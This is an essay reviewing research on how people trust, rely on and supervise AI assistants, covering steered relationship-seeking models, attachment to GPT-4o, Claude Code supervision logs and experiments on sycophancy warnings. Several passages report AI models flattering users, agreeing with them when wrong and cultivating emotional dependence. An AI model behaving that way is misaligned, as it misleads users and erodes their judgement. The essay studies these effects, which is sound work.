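How often people return to an assistant and how much they enjoy it can move in opposite directions, though both are usually treated as signs of the same thing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. For example, a heavy smoker may want each cigarette more than he enjoys it.

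The researchers made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest, then added or subtracted different amounts of it. A sample of 2,028 people, representative of UK adults, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Eighty-nine percent of participants finished.

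In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the others rose. A company that compared the versions for only one day would have found an advantage almost three times as large as the one that lasted.

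Wanting, by contrast, increased. The sadness participants reported each week about their conversations ending grew by about two points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions were also more interested in AI companionship in future. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

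Meanwhile, ratings of helpfulness stayed flat and hardly differed between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. This seems to conflict with the rise in usefulness in the five-day trial, but the systems and tasks were different, and five days is too short to show whether a rise continues after the first week.

In the result most relevant to trust, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the model more than people who discussed politics, but found it less helpful. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking people whether they acted on the model's advice, used its information or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. Those who discussed emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. Over the month they rated the model 4.3 points less helpful, and that gap also widened from session to session. People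 talking about their own lives have more opportunity to use advice than people debating tax policy, which could explain the initial gap in reliance. It explains less well why that gap grew while their helpfulness ratings fell further behind.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. About a quarter would have done so if both ratings had drifted at random, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern.

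The growth in sadness has a similar weakness. Most of it came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the model, so they may have been reacting to the loss rather than becoming steadily more attached. But both effects also appeared in less extreme versions. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

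### Attachment to GPT-4o

The protest over GPT-4o shows that people can strongly want to keep a model regardless of how reliable it is. The protest began when OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 and continued after the company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Many users wanted GPT-4o back even though OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to it for flattering users by August 2025, and described lower levels of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5.

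Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published between August 2025 and March 2026. The people who wrote them valued the way GPT-4o talked and the relationship they had built with it over time. They also argued that the replacement was inadequate and that OpenAI had made an unreasonable decision.

People can miss a familiar AI companion without believing that its answers are right. A woman who has confided in GPT-4o for a year may know that it flatters her and still want it back. Her attachment has lasted, but it isn't sustained trust in the sense used here, because discovering more of the model's mistakes might not weaken it. A researcher could separate the two by asking her whether she would miss the model, and then whether she would act on its answer about a dose of medicine.

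Some protesters did consider reliability, however. A novelist whose long instructions worked well with GPT-4o could reasonably doubt that they would work with another model, and OpenAI later accepted that some users needed more time to move their work. The posts come from people who chose to use a campaign hashtag, and one person could write many of them. We can therefore learn from Wu's data what the campaigners cared about, but not how many of GPT-4o's users felt the same.

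### Usage records as measures of trust

Product logs can record behaviour that is closer to trust than return visits are. Researchers can count how often people verify an answer, override it, edit it before using it, or approve an action before the system takes it. These counts miss checks made outside the product, such as a patient's call to a pharmacist about a chatbot's answer. They also do not record people's reasons, and the insurance clerk may edit every letter only because she dislikes the assistant's greeting.

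Coding assistants produce the most detailed records of this kind. As Baltes and colleagues explain, the companies behind them can see which suggestions developers accept, reject, or change before adding them to a project. Baltes and colleagues object to treating acceptance as trust, and add that even if it did measure trust, it could not show that the trust was appropriate. Developers can accept code that contains a security hole or that their colleagues will be unable to maintain.

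Coding agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of suggesting a line at a time, allow other measures of trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

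Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people had changed how they supervised the agent but had not stopped supervising it.

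Anthropic offers other explanations. Some users may always have wanted automatic approval and taken a while to change the default setting. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Even if nobody ever changed their habits, the share of people who approve automatically could rise from 20% among newcomers to 40% among those with 750 sessions. This would happen if each newcomer either always or never approved automatically, and those who always did were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic could test this by following a fixed group of accounts from their first session to their 750th.

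Interruptions are also an ambiguous measure of trust. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for them and found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone. The published averages don't show whether people interrupted the same sessions they had approved automatically. They may have watched some sessions closely and left others alone.

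A larger sample doesn't solve these problems. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, so such a sample gives a broad picture of many users but little evidence of how one person's habits change.

### When less checking is reasonable

Whether people should check less as they gain experience depends on how often the system is wrong and what its mistakes cost. If a check always finds an error, checking is worthwhile when

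*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the cost of missing an error and *c* is the cost of a check. Suppose that the insurance clerk needs two minutes to check a letter, and that a wrong letter costs her an hour to put right. She should check if more than one letter in 30 is wrong, or about 3.3%. If she learns that the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, it is sensible to stop.

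Some philosophers connect trust with not monitoring. Baltes and colleagues describe the idea that someone who monitors another party can be disappointed by it but not betrayed. On this view, checking less would be part of what trusting means. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party, which separates trust from monitoring. For measurement, it is better to keep the two separate, as Scharowski does with trust and reliance.

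A study of people with diabetes suggests that it often isn't the whole reason. In *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?*, Meng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 patients in five rounds between 2017 and 2025. Over that time, the technology moved from meters that test a drop of blood to continuous glucose sensors, and then to systems that predict glucose levels and deliver insulin automatically.

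The researchers describe three stages. Patients began by comparing readings, checking them and working out what had caused a change. They then increasingly acted on the system's conclusions without interpreting the data themselves. Finally, some reached a state the researchers call "continued use with cognitive disengagement", in which they kept wearing the device but rarely questioned it and responded only to alarms. Some people skipped a stage or returned to an earlier one.

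Meng and colleagues distinguish this disengagement from both trust and over-reliance. A patient can disengage from a device that is always right, without deciding that it deserves her trust. The causes they identify include tiredness with the amount of information and designs that reduce complex data to a simple signal. They also interviewed 15 clinicians, designers and vendors, and found that disengagement resulted partly from reasonable aims, such as getting patients to act quickly and sparing them effort.

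These patients would probably look like successes in a usage log, because they wear their devices continuously and respond to alarms. Their disengagement matters when a sensor fails without raising an alarm, because the patient then has to judge her own condition and may not have done so for years.

The study can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of better devices, because both changed together. A patient with an automatic insulin system has less to interpret than she had with a meter, and she may have wanted that. The researchers studied 37 patients to explain how disengagement develops, not to measure how common it is. They say they haven't tested whether the same pattern occurs outside diabetes care.

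### Telling earned trust from complacency

Suppose three clerks at the insurance company, Dina, Emil and Farah, each checked every letter in January but only 300 out of 1,000 in July. The log shows the same drop for all three. Dina's tool still gets 5% of letters wrong, and she picks letters to check at random. Emil's tool also gets 5% wrong, but he has learned which letters to doubt and checks those. Farah picks at random too, but her tool has improved and now gets only 1% wrong.

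| July, per 1,000 letters | Dina | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Letters checked | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Errors found | 15 | 45 | 3 |
| Error rate among unchecked letters | 5% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Planted errors found, out of 20 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

An audit of the letters the clerks sent without checking separates Dina from the others. In 200 such letters from each clerk, a supervisor would expect to find ten errors among Dina's, one or two among Emil's and two among Farah's. Dina's error rate of 5% is above the 3.3% at which a two-minute check is worthwhile, so she is checking too little. Emil's and Farah's rates are below it. The audit doesn't require the clerks to change how they work, but it does require someone who can recognise a wrong letter.

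Planting known errors that resemble real ones gives different information. Emil finds 18 out of 20, which shows that he can tell which letters to doubt. Dina and Farah each find six, although Dina is careless and Farah has good reason to relax. A company that used only planted errors would treat Dina and Farah alike, so it also needs to know how often the tool makes real mistakes.

Even then, Farah may just have been lucky that the tool improved in the same month that she stopped checking out of boredom. To find out, the company could plant the 20 errors in a single week's 200 letters, a rate of 10%. At her usual rate of checking, she would find about one a day. If she starts to check more, her trust still responds to failure. If she finds six errors by Friday and carries on as before, she is probably following a habit. This is a version of Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust,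 in which researchers make a system worse and see whether trust falls.

Planted errors make the tool look worse than it is, so the company should tell Farah about them afterwards, or she may waste time on checks she doesn't need. Clerks who know they might be tested may also check more than usual.

At the end of their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to suggest alternative uses for a household object with help from the AI. The researchers had planted some impossible ideas among the AI's suggestions. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ideas, though everyone was paid in full. People with personalised chatbots did not accept significantly more of the impossible ideas than people without. But everyone did the task only once, at the end, so the trial can't show whether five days of use had made them less careful. The researchers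 could have tested that by giving the task to a random half of participants after the first day instead.

Anthropic comes closest to combining supervision records with task results. Among its own staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This resembles Farah's case, since people stepped in less as the tool got better. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a higher success rate doesn't show how many errors people missed. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of automatically approved sessions from new and experienced users. If experienced users had let through fewer serious errors than new users on tasks of similar difficulty, that would suggest their lighter supervision was justified.

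Such audits will be harder in other fields. Anthropic notes that programmers can test code by running it, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Planting errors can also be dangerous, because a patient who receives a false glucose reading may inject insulin in response. Researchers could instead compare her device's readings with blood tests to see how often it is wrong, then show her old readings that contain a known sensor fault and ask what she would do.

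## Whether people can examine and revise their own trust

The insurance company could ask Farah why she checks fewer letters than she did in January. She might correctly answer that the tool now makes fewer mistakes, but she might have thought of this only because somebody asked. An audit of her letters shows that her level of checking suits the tool. Reflexive trust requires that she knows why it does and would change her habits if the reason no longer held, and the audit doesn't show either of these.

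### Möllering's leap of faith and Baier's test

Möllering (2006), in *Trust*, groups explanations of trust under reason, routine and reflexivity. His chapter *The Leap of Faith* applies them to film crews, whose members often have to trust strangers from the first day. They have a reason to, because a failed film reflects badly on everyone who made it. They also follow routines, since everyone knows roughly what a camera operator does. And they build trust "reflexively", by which Möllering means that it grows in small steps, as good experiences encourage people to risk more. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe, then a cover letter, then tax advice builds trust in this way, perhaps without ever asking herself why she trusts it.

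Möllering argues that reason, routine and reflexivity can support trust but never complete it. Some uncertainty always remains, and a person who trusts acts as if it had been resolved in her favour. If he is right, no user can fully justify her trust, and a test of reflexive trust shouldn't require her to. But trust need not be blind. In *Why do we trust?* (2006), Möllering adds that people set uncertainty aside knowing they may have to face it again if the facts contradict their expectations.

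In 1986, the philosopher Annette Baier proposed a test of whether a trust relationship is morally sound. The relationship fails if either party relies on a quality in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Her main example is a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. If he counts on her fear of his anger, or she counts on his failure to notice what she does, the relationship fails the test. If they count on each other's love for the children, knowing this does no harm and may even help. Baier allowed for exceptions, such as security services, which people may reasonably trust even though they keep secrets from them.

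A woman might trust an assistant because it praises her business plan. The company behind the assistant is a party to this trust in Baier's sense, though the assistant itself isn't. If the company keeps her subscription because she enjoys praise and can't judge for herself whether it's deserved, it relies on a weakness she would try to correct if she knew about it. She relies on the assistant to tell her if the plan is bad. Once she learns that it praises most plans, its praise is almost worthless as evidence that hers is good.

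A man going through a divorce could pass the same test if he wants a sympathetic listener and uses a chatbot because he knows it will take his side. His trust doesn't depend on being unaware of the chatbot's bias. He would fail if he also treated its agreement as proof that the divorce was his wife's fault. Whether someone passes depends on what they trust the chatbot to do.

Baier expected people to become less gullible once they learned that someone was relying on their gullibility. Whether this happens with AI is an empirical question.

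### Five abilities to measure

A single question can't measure reflexive trust. The table divides it into five abilities and gives a procedure for each.

| Ability | Procedure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stating one's grounds | Ask why a user trusts the assistant for a task, then change that feature and see whether her trust changes | Proposal |
| Predicting failures | Ask which questions the assistant will get wrong, before she sees its answers | Proposal, though standard scores exist |
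| Choosing when to verify | Give her a limited number of checks and count the errors she finds | Proposal, though researchers do count checks |
| Knowing how good her own judgement is | Ask how confident she is in each decision, then compare this with the results | Tested measures |
| Revising trust | Measure trust with and without new information about the assistant | Tested in experiments, but with no standard form |

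### Stating one's grounds

A researcher can ask a user why she trusts an assistant for a particular task, then grade how reflective her answer is. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) describes a scheme by Fleck and Fitzpatrick whose levels run from plain description to critical reflection. "I use it for contracts" is a description. "It was right about my last ten contracts, but none of them was under foreign law" would score higher, because the user gives a reason and sees its limits. Akhtar graded designs rather than users, and found that only 12 of 134 interactive systems supported reflection beyond description. The systems were hand-picked examples, so the share may differ among ordinary products.

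People can give a good explanation for their trust that is still false. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, but their own participants trusted the persona that put accuracy first less than they trusted the ordinary assistant. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer when the outcome favoured them. A user who says they trust an assistant because it's fair may therefore be sincere but wrong about the cause.

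People also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

A researcher can test someone's stated reason for trusting an AI system by varying the feature it names. Suppose a user says she trusts an assistant because it cites sources. The researcher could show her some answers with working sources and some without, and separately vary whether the answers agree with her. If her trust changes with agreement but not with the sources, she has misidentified her reason. This test applies the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues suggested for warranted trust to one reason at a time.

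### Predicting failures and choosing when to verify

A researcher could show a user 20 questions and ask her to predict which ones the assistant will get wrong. The AUC can score her predictions for discrimination, meaning how well they separate the assistant's wrong answers from its right ones. Because she hasn't seen the answers, their length or fluency can't sway her.

She could then choose five answers to check. If four of the 20 are wrong, five random checks would find one error on average, so a user who finds three is choosing well.

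To choose well, people need some clue about where the errors are, and the assistant's confidence can provide one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. In the paper's experiment, people also made better decisions when the AI's confidence did this well.

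For example, suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases but equally confident in all of them. A user who is right 60% of the time on her own does best to accept every answer. A second assistant is right in only 75 cases, but it marks 30 answers as doubtful, including 20 of its 25 errors. If she accepts the other 70 answers and works out the 30 doubtful cases herself, she gets 65 and 18 right, for a total of 83.

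However, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a language model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Such estimates may help a user decide which answers to check without helping them choose between assistants.

### Knowing how good one's own judgement is

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well people's confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. It resembles discrimination, except that people judge their own decisions instead of the AI's answers.

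Suppose a user makes 20 decisions about whether to accept an answer, and gets 12 right and eight wrong. She feels sure about nine of the right decisions and two of the wrong ones. Her AUC is 0.75. Someone who felt sure about all 20 would score 0.5, however many were right.

Sensitivity differs from calibration. A person who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one separates them perfectly but is overconfident.

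The AUC also depends on the task, because people notice their errors more easily when a task is easy. Psychologists therefore use a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A user who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes dividing meta-d′ by d′ to express sensitivity relative to performance. If this user's meta-d′ is 1, her ratio is 0.5, so her confidence reflects only part of the information behind her decisions.

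Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI makes people better at judging themselves. De Jong describes work by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which language models improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy. Most participants sent only one prompt.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with and without a language model were both overconfident, but those with the model were better calibrated. They may still have been no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Suppose a novice is 50% confident and right 20% of the time without AI, then 70% confident and right 55% of the time with it. Her overconfidence halves, from 30 points to 15, because her accuracy rises more than her confidence.

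An assistant that agrees with a user can also make her more confident by limiting the evidence she sees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this by asking people to discover a hidden rule about numbers. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and a person guesses "increasing even numbers", then 2, 4, 6 fits both, but 3, 7, 8 would show her that her guess is too narrow. An ordinary chatbot reduced discovery of the rule and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to provide confirming examples. Everything such a chatbot shows her can be true, so checking its answers one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

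*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. One possible reason is that fluent answers make a question seem easier than it is. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant answers weakened the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor their own thinking. The review looked only for negative effects, so it can't show how often AI helps.

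### Revising trust after a disclosure

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether knowledge makes people less gullible. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first banner identified the chatbot as AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this harms relationships and well-being.

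The first banner had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the other two compared with no label, in standard deviations. The results in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy and harm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
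| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that explicit warnings change how people see the chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The longer warning lowered trust in performance and the feeling of being in the right by nearly the same amount (0.11 and 0.09), though only the first result was statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance that they would conclude a label had no meaningful effect on influence only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results for influence in the table, only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair met that standard.

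Still, the warnings probably left most of the influence in place. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier live-chat experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to a condemning one. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the largest reduction within the new experiment's margin of error (0.20 standard deviations) is 0.3 points.

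The warnings were also general. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought flattery affects other people but not them. A stronger test would tell each person what the model had done in her own conversation. The researchers did this in a debriefing, but only after the final ratings. If they had asked participants again after the debriefing, they would have learned whether people withdrew their trust and whether they reconsidered the conflict.

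A disclosure that leaves trust unchanged is hard to interpret. The user may have ignored it, or she may have known already, like the holiday assistant's user who had assumed airlines paid for placement. Researchers therefore need to ask people beforehand what they think the assistant does, and to disclose facts that should affect trust, since people are right not to react to trivial ones.

### How users detect sycophancy for themselves

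Some people notice sycophancy without a warning. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from July to December 2025, and searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy.

Many users noticed exaggerated praise, such as a chatbot calling an ordinary question "beautiful". One person tested whether ChatGPT would object to weak business ideas, and it didn't. Some asked the same question in different ways and found that the answer changed to match the wording, while others compared ChatGPT with other chatbots, books or a web search.

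Some users then wrote instructions telling the chatbot to challenge them, asked questions without hinting at the answer they wanted, or skipped the compliments. Others switched to another chatbot or stopped asking for personal advice. One person had been convinced that a project would succeed. They lost all motivation when they learned that the praise was flattery, and they no longer trusted the praise or their own judgement.

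Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions and 1.3% concerned damage to trust. About as many discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy (10%) as serious concerns (9.5%), and some users valued the affirmation as emotional support. These are rough counts based on word lists, and they cover only people who chose to discuss the subject, so they can't show how many users never notice sycophancy.

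Users can also be wrong about when a model is flattering them. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and versions after May as overly agreeable, but OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update because it flattered users.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) offer a tested measure of whether people perceive sycophancy. They developed it with 877 people who read conversations between a user and a chatbot. Its eight items cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Readers gave higher scores to chatbots instructed to flatter and agree.

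A researcher could first use the scale to find out whether users notice flattery, and then ask whether they discount it. However, these readers judged other people's conversations, and people may notice flattery more easily when a chatbot takes a stranger's side than when it takes their own. Two of the eight items also concern enthusiasm, so a lively chatbot that criticised the user would still score some points.

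### Questioning the AI but not oneself

Even people trained in reflection may reflect on the AI instead of themselves. *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) tested a tool that helps researchers find themes in large collections of text. The tool draws on reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers examine how their own perspective shapes what they find. Eighteen researchers each used it to analyse 30 Reddit discussions in a session of just over two hours.

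Participants could edit the concepts, codes and themes that the tool suggested, and the experimenter prompted them to reflect when needed. They often questioned the suggestions, for example when a quotation didn't match its label. But they tended to reflect on whether the AI was right rather than on their own assumptions, and novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much.

By the last stage, the tool's themes matched the participants' final versions perfectly. The earlier corrections may have led the tool to suggest excellent themes, or participants may have been tired and happy to accept what they saw. One participant said that the tool's output "again verifies what I'm thinking and also builds upon it". Such agreement is a weak reason to trust the tool, because it built its suggestions from each participant's own research questions and chosen papers.

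A study could measure both kinds of reflection by asking participants to record their expectations before they see any output, then counting how often they revise the AI's suggestions and how often they revise their own expectations.

### Healthy distrust

Reflection may lead a person to distrust a system that works well. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that such distrust can be desirable and defines healthy distrust as a justified, careful stance towards particular ways of using AI.

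Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that uses AI to estimate a customer's risk of illness and raises her premium. Independent agencies have certified the system, but the insurer would gain from overestimating her risk. They think she may be right to distrust the system even if the insurer has never overcharged anyone. An accuracy test alone wouldn't answer her concern, which is about who uses the estimate and why.

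Healthy distrust, as Paaßen and colleagues describe it, is more precise than doubting AI in general. A person can trust a system with the tasks it was built for but distrust it with others, which fits the evidence that trust and distrust are not simply opposites. But Paaßen and colleagues don't provide a way to measure healthy distrust, and people could use the word "healthy" to excuse any suspicion they already had.

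To test whether distrust is targeted, researchers could describe the same risk estimate in two settings. In one, a doctor uses it to plan check-ups, and in the other, an insurer uses it to set premiums. If a woman rates the system as equally accurate in both settings but objects only to the insurer's use, her distrust depends on the purpose. If she objects equally to both, she may distrust AI in general.

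### Does reflection help?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether too much critical reflection, like too much monitoring, is incompatible with trust. Much sound trust is also habitual. People take medicine from a pharmacy without reviewing their reasons for trusting it, and they would gain little from reviewing them every time.

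Reflexive trust requires that people be able to examine their reasons for trusting an AI system, but they don't need to do so constantly. A clerk who used an AI tool for 40 letters a day and reflected for two minutes on each would lose 80 minutes. She could instead reflect for ten minutes after the tool is updated, or when she first uses it for a more serious task. Researchers should therefore test whether people can explain and revise their trust when something changes, instead of rewarding them for how much they reflect.

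Prompts to reflect don't help everyone equally. In research that de Jong describes, making people think before they accept advice most helped those who enjoyed effortful thinking. De Jong also warns that users may learn to click through repeated prompts, and that companies have little reason to slow people down when a rival's tool is faster. Prompts may also replace the habit they are meant to build if people examine their trust only when prompted.

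Single-session experiments like those with warning labels and DeTAILS can't answer these questions. A longer trial could prompt people to reflect for several weeks, remove the prompts, and then make the assistant worse at one task. If people noticed, checked more of that work and could explain why, they would have kept the ability to examine and revise their trust after the prompts stopped. In a field study that de Jong cites, logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. That resembles reflexive trust, but it is unclear whether they would have revised their trust if the system had changed.
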